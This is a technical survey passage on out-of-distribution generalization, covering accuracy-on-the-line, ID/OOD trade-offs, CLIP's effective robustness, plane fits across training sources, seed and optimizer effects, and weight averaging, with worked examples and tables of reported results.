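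Waterbirds is weaker evidence about real-world data because it is synthetic, and its makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. Accuracy on the worst group is also a different measure from accuracy on a second dataset. In CivilComments, for example, a model can improve on average but get worse on one small group without any change in where the comments come from.

The plots also highlight each run's epochs with the best ID and best OOD accuracy, which exaggerates the trade-off. By definition, the best-OOD epoch can't have lower OOD accuracy than the best-ID epoch, or higher ID accuracy. Unless the two epochs coincide or tie, a line between them will therefore slope downwards even if the accuracies fluctuate at random. A large gap is still evidence of a trade-off, but the small one in the yearbook data could be partly noise.

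Teney and colleagues also searched earlier publications for inverse patterns, many of which those publications had given little attention. They found inverse patterns on three benchmarks where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and bell-shaped curves in a study that reused fine-tuned models. They also cited later work by Naganuma and colleagues, who varied training settings more widely and found a wider range of patterns. The search does not show how common these patterns are, which Teney and colleagues said they could not easily estimate.

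### One more spurious feature

Teney and colleagues also proved that a trade-off can arise in a simple linear setting, where the task is to predict a number y. Some features are invariant, meaning that they predict y equally well in both datasets. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on the dataset. Under mild conditions, adding another spurious feature to a linear regression fitted to ID data lowers the ID error. It also raises the OOD error if the amount of noise changes enough between the datasets.

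A small example makes this concrete. Let y = x + ε, where x is the invariant feature and ε is noise that x can't predict. The spurious feature is s = y + αη, where η is more noise. All three of x, ε and η are independent, and both noises have variance 1. A model that predicts

x + c(s − x)

relies on the spurious feature to the extent c, and its average squared error is

(1 − c)² + c²α².

Suppose α is 0.5 in the ID data. A regression on x alone has c = 0, and a regression on both features has c = 0.8, which minimises the ID error. The rows in between represent models that use the spurious feature less than the second regression does.

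| Reliance on the spurious feature (c) | ID error (α = 0.5) | OOD error, milder shift (α = 1) | OOD error, stronger shift (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |

Under the stronger shift, a little reliance on s reduces both errors, but beyond c = 0.2, further reductions in ID error increase OOD error. The Camelyon17 plots had the same shape, with OOD accuracy rising and then falling. Under the milder shift, the two errors fall together for longer, and the trade-off appears only among the models with the lowest ID error.

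The table's columns differ in their data and its rows in their models. A researcher who compares only models near c = 0.8 will see no trade-off under either shift, and one whose test data is only mildly shifted will see little of it whatever the models. In their audit of benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this to test data whose shifts do too little harm, while Teney and colleagues attribute much of it to the models. These explanations are compatible. Teney and colleagues also arranged the patterns by severity of shift, from a rising line under mild shifts to a vertical streak, then an inverse correlation, and then a low horizontal line when no model does well on the shifted data. But they had no independent measure of severity, and their pooled plot shows that Camelyon17 can move from one category to another when the models change.

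More training data from the same source wouldn't remove the trade-off, and in the example would only fix c more precisely at 0.8. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen made a related complaint about a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets is enough for models to perform accurately in practice.

### The circularity of selecting by ID accuracy

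Researchers who develop methods for unfamiliar data usually train many versions of a model and report one, often the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing that version. The paper released DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine methods and three such rules, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods.

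Teney and colleagues objected that studies that select models by ID accuracy can't discover a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. These studies discard any model that gains OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy before anyone compares the two. Researchers who then see no trade-off may conclude that selecting by ID accuracy is safe, although their selection removed the evidence against it.

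They gave two examples. In a 2022 comparison of vision networks, Angarano and colleagues kept only the versions with the best ID accuracy and trained every network for the same large number of epochs. The 2023 paper introducing Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious features, reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but all its methods had an ID accuracy of 98% to 99%. A correlation of either sign would be very hard to detect in such a narrow range.

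This is a strong objection to studies that select models and then draw conclusions about trade-offs. It applies less to the founding studies of accuracy-on-the-line. Miller and colleagues included many models with poor ID accuracy, but most of them did poorly because they had little data, little training or a simple algorithm, rather than because they avoided a misleading cue.

There is also a good reason to select models by ID accuracy. Choosing the model with the best OOD accuracy requires labelled OOD data, which a method meant for unseen data shouldn't have. For this reason, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) calls for less leakage of information from the test data. A hospital with no labelled slides of its own may have no better guide than ID accuracy, even if it is sometimes wrong. This justifies using ID accuracy to choose a model for practical use,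 but it doesn't justify leaving other models off a plot meant to test whether ID accuracy is a good guide. Teney and colleagues recommended tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one dataset.

### Models that nobody would deploy

Many of the 24,000 diversified classifiers are less accurate on ID data than an ordinary classifier, and it is debatable whether they belong on the plot.

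The argument for leaving out the diversified classifiers is that the diversity loss makes them drop useful features only to increase diversity. Mixing in random guesses is enough to move a model off the line, so the conjecture can't cover every model, and Miller and colleagues restricted it to models trained to minimise average error. The diversified classifiers were also trained for diversity. On this view, the evidence against the conjecture comes from the ordinary models. Their trade-off on Camelyon17 is only a point or two wide, so the preprint abstracts matter more.

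The case for including these models is that calling them undeployable because of their ID accuracy assumes that ID accuracy is a good guide, which is the point in dispute. A hospital with unusual scanners should prefer whichever model does best on its own slides. Random guessing makes a good model worse on both datasets, whereas some diversified classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues' relative robustness, which compares OOD accuracy before and after a change, distinguishes these cases. If the line is a property of the two datasets, it should hold whether or not anyone wants to use the model.

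Whether to include the diversified classifiers depends on the claim being made. Someone forecasting the OOD accuracy of the next ordinary network can reasonably leave them out, but anyone claiming that no model can gain OOD accuracy by giving up ID accuracy has to include them, because a single clear exception refutes that claim.

Researchers should choose which models to include by how the models were trained, not by their accuracies. Keeping only models with high ID accuracy leaves a narrow vertical strip of the plot. Keeping only the models that no other model beats on both tests makes the plot slope downwards whatever the data, because among those models higher ID accuracy always means lower OOD accuracy.

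Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between classifiers built on the same frozen features, which does not show that a trade-off is unavoidable. Better features can improve ID and OOD accuracy at once. According to Teney and colleagues, the best methods on Camelyon17 add knowledge about the task and have higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in their experiments.

### A larger collection of models

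Salaudeen and colleagues' 2025 study of aggregation, which cited Teney and colleagues' findings, is the closest recent test. Salaudeen's group used image models with more than 35 architectures, with and without pretraining and with many training settings. On Camelyon17, the correlation was positive at both hospitals, although the rank correlation at one was only 0.48. On CivilComments, the correlation across 710 language models was 0.98 and the rank correlation was 0.90. Teney and colleagues had found a trade-off on that dataset, but they measured accuracy on the worst group and used only one small network, BERT-tiny.

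So a large and varied collection of models doesn't necessarily reveal an inverse correlation. This counts against the idea that researchers miss the pattern only because they train too few models. It is weaker evidence against a trade-off within a single network, because Salaudeen and colleagues pooled different architectures, as did the earlier study in the plot where the trade-off was hidden. They also used no diversity loss, and their two hospitals don't appear to include the one in Teney and colleagues' main plots.

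Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether they had enough models by estimating how many it takes before one more changes the correlation by less than 1%. For Camelyon17, the estimate was 610, well below the 944 they trained. A stable correlation shows that adding more models of the same kinds would change little, but not what would happen with a kind of model that nobody trained.

Another of their checks suggests that architectural variety matters to some extent. They used some families of architecture to search for groups of test images on which the correlation is negative, then tested those groups with different families. On chest X-rays the correlation remained negative, but it was weaker than when they used the same families for both the search and the test. They suggested that different architectures may learn different spurious cues or use them differently. Teney and colleagues had put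 more emphasis on what architectures have in common, and warned that varying the architecture does not necessarily produce very different behaviour.

A more direct test would train whole networks with the diversity loss and plot each one separately throughout training. Teney and colleagues knew of no such experiment and attributed its absence to the amount of computing it would need.

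## Whether separate lines survive a change of reference test set

Most of the evidence that image models trained on different data follow different lines comes from plots with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues object that this axis measures different things for different models. ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet is already OOD for a CLIP model trained on web photos, so CLIP's score there may understate its ID accuracy. If so, the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts too low an OOD accuracy for CLIP, which makes CLIP look robust.

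The choice of reference test set can affect how robust a model appears. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) added ImageNet's training images to about 200 million captioned images from LAION. With these added to its training data, CLIP's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet but fell from 44.8% to 44.0% on ObjectNet. Measured against the ImageNet line, CLIP lost effective robustness on ObjectNet, mainly because its training data now included images from the same distribution as the ImageNet test set.

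### The reversal

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photos that Fang and colleagues had also used. They measured out-of-distribution accuracy on ImageNetV2. When they plotted it against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was higher, except at very low accuracies. When they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC photos, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher. Each group looked more robust when the reference test came from the other group's data.

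The same thing happened with CIFAR-10.2. ImageNet models did better than CIFAR-10 models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, which is the zero-shot advantage Miller and colleagues had found. But they did worse than CIFAR-10 models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

An invented example shows how one rule can produce both pictures. Suppose that every model, whatever its training data, obeys

logit(OOD) = 0.5 × logit(ImageNet) + 0.5 × logit(YFCC) − 0.4,

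and that each model scores 0.4 logits higher on the test from its own source than on the other one.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | YFCC accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.0% | 61.0% | 56.1% |
| YFCC | 70.0% | 77.7% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| YFCC | 61.0% | 70.0% | 56.1% |

The first two models tie on ImageNet, and the YFCC model is 9.5 points ahead out of distribution. The last two tie on YFCC, and the ImageNet model is 9.5 points ahead out of distribution. In a three-dimensional plot of ImageNet, YFCC and out-of-distribution accuracy, all four points lie on one plane. The two separate lines appear only when the plot omits one of the ID accuracies.

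### Fitting a plane

Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the line with a plane:

1. They made one ID test set for each training source.
2. They trained models on each source, on random subsets of 5% to 50% of it, and on mixtures of the two sources.
3. They scored every model on both ID test sets and on the OOD test set, using only classes that all three share.
4. They fitted a plane to the scores on the logit scale by least squares.

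If x and y are a model's two ID accuracies, the plane predicts an OOD accuracy of

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b),

where w₁, w₂ and b are the fitted numbers and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is now the model's OOD accuracy minus β(x, y).

ID accuracies tend to rise and fall together among models trained on a single source. Models trained on a mixture of both sources matter because they fill in the space between the two single-source groups.

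Unlike ImageNet, YFCC and LAION have only captions or tags, not class labels. Shi and colleagues labelled their pictures automatically by searching the text for ImageNet class names and keeping a picture only if its text matched exactly one class. They then held out 50 pictures from each class that had at least 100, which gave 22,550 test pictures in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION.

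These test sets are rough. A caption can name something that isn't in the picture, and a CLIP model trained on similar captions may have learned to make the same mistake, so part of its advantage on the home test could be skill at guessing captions. The pictures also aren't a random sample of the source, since most web captions don't name exactly one ImageNet class and the mix of classes in the source is far from even.

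### How much of the gap disappears

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shi and colleagues used 148 models, with 21 trained on CIFAR-10, 89 on ImageNet and 38 on mixtures. Replacing the line with a plane raised R² on CIFAR-10.2 from 0.981 to 0.996 and reduced the average prediction error from 2.22 to 0.95 percentage points. The ImageNet models' effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56 there, and from 2.77 to −0.52 on CINIC-10. The change was smaller on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where the line already had an R² of 0.996. The CIFAR-10 models there were 1.68 points below the line and still 1.43 below the plane.

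The next table covers the ImageNet-like tests, with 103 models in the YFCC comparison and 107 in the LAION comparison. It gives effective robustness in points, averaged over the models trained only on the web source.

| Web source | OOD test set | R², line | R², plane | Effective robustness, line | Effective robustness, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.69 | −0.16 |
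| YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 3.44 | 1.07 |
| YFCC | ImageNet Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| LAION | ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | ImageNet Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Averaged over the four tests, the LAION models' advantage fell from 5.96 points to zero. The zero is partly luck, because a gain on ObjectNet cancels losses on two other tests. The YFCC models kept an average advantage of 0.77 points.

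These figures somewhat overstate how well the plane fits. Adding a second predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit for the models used in the fit. The web-trained models were also used to fit the plane, which pulls their average residual towards zero. Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting their line only to standard models.

Predictions for models left out of the fit are better evidence. When Shi and colleagues fitted the plane without the mixtures, it predicted the mixtures' OOD accuracies with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 points, compared with 0.5 to 2.0 when the fit included them. They also tested models trained by other groups and CLIP models that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet themselves, none of which had been used in any fit.

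| Model | Pretraining data | Average, line | Average, plane | Sketches only, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | −1.31 |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 2.49 |
| CLIP from the SLIP team | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −4.16 |
| SLIP (CLIP combined with SimCLR) | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | 2.11 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 7.50 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with WiSE-FT | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 10.21 |

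All columns give effective robustness in points, and the averages are over the same four OOD tests. The first row is the most impressive result in the study. The OpenCLIP models are vision transformers trained on about 400 million images, while the CLIP models in the fit used ResNet image networks and were trained on at most 15 million images from LAION. The line's prediction for accuracy on sketches was 38.9 points too low, while the plane's was within 1.3 points.

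The plane fit fine-tuned models less well. WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the resulting models stayed 10 points above the plane on sketches. Ordinary fine-tuned models were 3.5 points above the line on sketches, but 7.5 above the plane. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT or SLIP, because the training distribution is unclear for a model with averaged weights or one that also trains on altered copies of its pictures.

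They also advised against replacing the line with the plane when all the models have the same training data, because the two can then rank models very differently. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones) was −0.49. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the plane's error there is only about half a point and the ranking may be mostly noise.

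### Why a plane can fit when the data differ

Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. But the plane can't refute the view that training data determine which line a model falls on.

The simple two-class model behind Nguyen and colleagues' mixing results shows why. There, a classifier's probit on a test set is proportional to the cosine between the directions that separate the classes in the test data and in the training data. Call the directions of the two training sources u and v, each of length 1, and suppose that each source has a matching ID test set. The OOD direction t can always be written as

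t = a × u + c × v + r,

where r is at right angles to both u and v. A classifier trained on either source, or on a mixture, learns a combination of u and v, so r has no effect on its accuracy. If the test sets are equally noisy, then almost exactly

probit(OOD) = a × probit(first ID) + c × probit(second ID).

The plane therefore fits any OOD test, however unequal the two sources are. Suppose u and v have a cosine of 0.6, and t has a cosine of 0.3 with u and 0.8 with v. Then a is −0.28 and c is 0.97. A model with 90% accuracy on its own source has an OOD accuracy of 65.0% if it learned from the first source and 84.7% if it learned from the second. Both models have an effective robustness of zero, although the choice of training data changes OOD accuracy by about 20 points.

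The reversal is more informative than the good fit. In this last example, the second source stays ahead whichever ID test is on the horizontal axis, so its advantage is not an artefact of the reference. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2 the order flipped, which suggests that neither training source was simply better for those tests. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models were ahead at equal ImageNet accuracy but about level at equal YFCC accuracy.

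### Sketches in the training data

The method assumes that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD test set. Shi and colleagues thought this reasonable for ImageNet, YFCC and LAION, which they considered much closer to one another than to sketches, for example. Later evidence makes this doubtful for LAION.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photos from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Renditions made up between 8% and 14% of LAION, depending on how strict the classifier was, but only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. The team then trained CLIP on three LAION collections of 57 million images each and tested it on sets from which they had removed misplaced images:

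| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photos and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photos. Its effective robustness, measured against the ImageNet line, stayed about the same on photos but was much lower on renditions.

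A large part of the LAION models' advantage on sketches comes from having sketches in their training data. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains some too, so LAION accuracy partly measures skill with sketches, and a plane that uses it will account for the advantage. This correction is right for someone asking whether CLIP does unusually well on styles absent from its training data, but wrong for someone choosing training data for a model that must recognise sketches.

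The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues seemed to conflict with this. They removed 8.3 million LAION images that were closer to a picture in the sketch test than anything in ImageNet's training set was. CLIP trained on the rest still scored 44.8% on sketches, down from 50.2%, while the ImageNet line predicted about 14%. But they had removed only close matches. The 2024 team examined a version of the data cleaned in this way for six test sets at once and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions. The two results are compatible if CLIP needs some sketches in its training data but not near-copies of the test sketches.

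### When the training data are unknown

The plane needs a test set for every training source, so it can't be applied directly to models whose developers keep their data private. Even with public data, Shi and colleagues compared only two sources at a time. Comparing more is possible in principle, but the fit would need many more trained models.

Partly for these reasons, ImageNet has remained a common reference. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models and reported that CLIP had the best effective robustness on all seven natural shifts but no gain on artificially corrupted images. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) used 127 ImageNet models as its baseline and found CLIP generally more robust on six visual factors. Neither comparison can separate robustness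 from the mismatch that Shi and colleagues described.

One way round the problem is to get more information out of ImageNet itself. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, a different team despite the shared surname, objected that the plane requires several evaluation runs. They measured how bad a model's mistakes on ImageNet are, using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Calling a cat a dog is a milder mistake than calling it a car, because cats and dogs share a closer category. The distance for one mistake is

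D = f(true class) − f(closest category that contains both classes),

where f measures how specific a category is, and the model's score is the average over its mistakes. A CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network had lower ImageNet accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.9% against 73.3%), but its mistakes were milder (6.33 against 6.54) and its ObjectNet accuracy was higher (39.8% against 31.6%).

Across 36 ordinary vision models and 39 trained with language, the R² for predicting OOD accuracy was:

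| OOD test set | From ImageNet accuracy | From severity of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

The severity measure can be computed without knowing the training data, and it puts both families roughly on one line for four of the five tests. But it is a far worse predictor than plain accuracy on ImageNetV2, and its average error on sketches was still 9 points. The doubt about the plane also applies to this measure. If models trained with language make milder mistakes and also do better on sketches, a measure that does little more than separate the two families will have a high R².

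Another option is to make every model familiar with the reference task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this for language models, using reinforcement learning and no separate training set. After this adaptation, model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed much more closely. For image models, the same approach would mean fitting every model to ImageNet first. That would make the reference fairer, but fitting CLIP to ImageNet also removes most of its effective robustness, so we would learn little about zero-shot use from the comparison.

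Collecting new test data doesn't solve the problem either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on data published after all of them had been trained, so the answers could not have leaked. A comparison of related models on the same series still showed an effect of familiarity from pretraining.

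## What optimizers, random seeds and checkpoints add to the plot

Models trained on the same task data can still differ in random seed, optimizer, learning rate and when training stops. Miller and colleagues found that changing the training time and several other settings only moved models along the CIFAR-10 line, but those models had no pretraining, and the check covered only a handful of shifts. Results depend more on these settings for pretrained models and on harsher tests.

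### Models that differ only in their seed

Changing the random seed is a very small change to a training recipe. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

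On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

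The range is so wide because the test is narrow. Only one of HANS's six broad categories varied this much, from 5% to 55%. If the six count equally, that range changes a model's overall HANS score by only about 8 points.

The result also fits poorly with the shared-mistakes view. On average, two of these models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs, so one could be right and the other wrong on at most about 7%. On the swapped sentences, the best and worst models differ in this way on 66%. Making very similar mistakes on ID data therefore didn't ensure similar accuracy on HANS. In Mania and Sra's terms, the shift broke the closeness condition, because examples that one model gets right and another gets wrong went from rare to common.

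Seeds usually matter less for image classifiers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a large BiT network, varying the seed and the method of initializing the new layer. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

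| Test set | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

The last four rows come from ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test images, here at full strength. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the ID data equally well and the data don't determine which one training will produce.

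They also reported that ImageNet accuracy barely predicted accuracy on the corrupted images within each group of copies. That is weak evidence against the line, because the copies' ImageNet accuracies are almost identical. The spread in their accuracy on the shifted test sets is more informative. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically differ by almost 3 points on pixelated images, but by only about a quarter of a point on ObjectNet.

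Even some of this spread is sampling noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to remove it. If a network's errors on different images were independent from one training run to the next, luck alone would produce a predictable amount of variance in its test score. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences between networks:

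real variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from independent errors),

where n is the number of test images. Across 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors would give 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.03. Choosing a lucky seed is therefore pointless. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

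Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on sketches. It grows with the shift, which Jordan couldn't explain, but even 0.257 points is too little to move a model visibly off the line.

### Twenty thousand models and five optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training examples. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared five optimizers using more than 20,000 models. Three of the five are forms of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the rule

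vₜ = γvₜ₋₁ + ηgₜ and θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − vₜ.

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate. Momentum SGD adds a fraction γ of the previous step, and plain SGD is the case γ = 0. Nesterov momentum is a variant of momentum SGD. The other two optimizers, RMSProp and Adam, are adaptive, which means they divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with small gradients can then move about as far as one with large gradients.

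The ten datasets were the seven in DomainBed, two collections of online comments and reviews, and the Backgrounds Challenge, which puts new backgrounds behind objects from ImageNet photos. Two more runs with other architectures brought the number of tasks to 12. For each optimizer and dataset, an automatic search usually tried hundreds of settings, looking for high accuracy on held-out ID data. The search covered far more recipes than earlier plots did, but it favored settings likely to give high ID accuracy.

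Naganuma and colleagues sorted the resulting plots into three patterns:

- **Linear returns:** OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy. Their example is DomainNet, which has photos, paintings, clip art and drawings of 345 kinds of object.
- **Increasing returns:** OOD accuracy rises faster as ID accuracy gets high. This happened on PACS, a smaller dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and on most of DomainBed.
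- **Diminishing returns:** OOD accuracy levels off while ID accuracy keeps rising, as on CivilComments.

Increasing returns alone don't contradict accuracy-on-the-line, since a line that is straight on the probit scale can curve upwards when plotted in percentages. The team therefore replotted the results on the probit scale. The points still didn't always form a straight line, though the evidence is visual, with no measure of fit. The same optimizers produced different patterns on different datasets, so the data must help determine the shape.

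Colored MNIST was designed to produce an inverse correlation, so it shouldn't count as a natural exception to the line. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. The models with the highest ID accuracy scored about 10% OOD, whichever optimizer the team used.

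The team's main claim is that non-adaptive optimizers give higher OOD accuracy than adaptive ones at the same ID accuracy, on 11 of the 12 tasks. But that count comes from the ten models with the highest ID accuracy for each optimizer, and these don't necessarily have equal ID accuracies. In a second comparison, which uses all the models in the highest of ten ID accuracy bands, non-adaptive optimizers do better on 9 of the 12 tasks. The table gives average OOD accuracy in percent for the best optimizer of each type.

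| Dataset | Ten best by ID, non-adaptive | Ten best by ID, adaptive | Highest band, non-adaptive | Highest band, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (worst group) | 50.4 | 33.1 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 79.0 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 69.1 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| DomainNet | 58.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.8 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
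| Rotated MNIST | 93.1 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 94.4 |

Both comparisons match models only loosely. The bands seem to be ten percentage points wide, so two models in the same band can differ a lot in ID accuracy. Many of the gaps between optimizers are also smaller than the spread among models with the same optimizer. Comparing the best of three non-adaptive optimizers with the best of two adaptive ones slightly favours the non-adaptive group, although momentum SGD alone still beats Adam on 10 tasks in the first comparison and 9 in the second.

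The clearest difference, 17 to 21 points, is on CivilComments, but the OOD measure there is again accuracy on the worst group. The Backgrounds Challenge is better evidence for image classifiers, because the best ID accuracy was the same for both optimizers and the networks had no pretraining. Adam's faster progress doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since stopping its training early made little difference on the three datasets where the team examined this most closely.

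### What happens during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues, whose work on dominance probability supports the shared-mistakes view, also tested networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The others were BiT networks pretrained on JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The pretrained networks started near the line, rose above it during fine-tuning and then moved back towards it. On ImageNetV2, the best ones peaked at about the same effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP. Networks trained from scratch stayed close to the line throughout, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' results.

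Whether a network returns all the way to the line depends on the test set. One large BiT network ended fine-tuning with almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but was still above the line on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

Adding pretraining images raised the peak, up to about 32 million images, and larger networks usually had higher peaks. The learning rate, the loss function, and the choice between training the whole network and only its last layer mattered little.

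Part of the peak follows from the definition of effective robustness, as the team warned. Their line for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 is

logit(OOD) = 0.832 × logit(ID) − 0.474.

The gap between this line and the line where OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy changes with ID accuracy. The table shows the effective robustness, in percentage points, of a model that closes the whole gap and of one that always closes 30% of it.

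| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | No loss of accuracy | 30% of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 38.4% | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 55.8% | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 98% | 94.1% | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The last column rises and then falls even though the model's advantage, as a share of the gap, never changes. When the team plotted the share of the gap instead, the peak disappeared and the curves mostly declined from the start. So fine-tuning does use up the advantage of pretraining, but the initial rise comes largely from how that advantage is measured.

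Published collections consist almost entirely of finished models. A pretrained BiT network appears in them as a single point near the ImageNetV2 line, and the plot doesn't show whether it was far above the line earlier in training. Similarly, the Camelyon17 trade-off was no longer visible when Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for the same number of epochs.

These checkpoints matter more for explaining the line than for choosing a model. Accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept rising as effective robustness fell, so someone who wanted the best classifier for ImageNetV2 would still pick the finished network.

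### Averaging the weights of two models

There are also models that no training run passes through. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced WiSE-FT, the weight-averaging method that Shi and colleagues later tested. If θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. For the largest CLIP model, the accuracies in percent were:

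| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Average of the two | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

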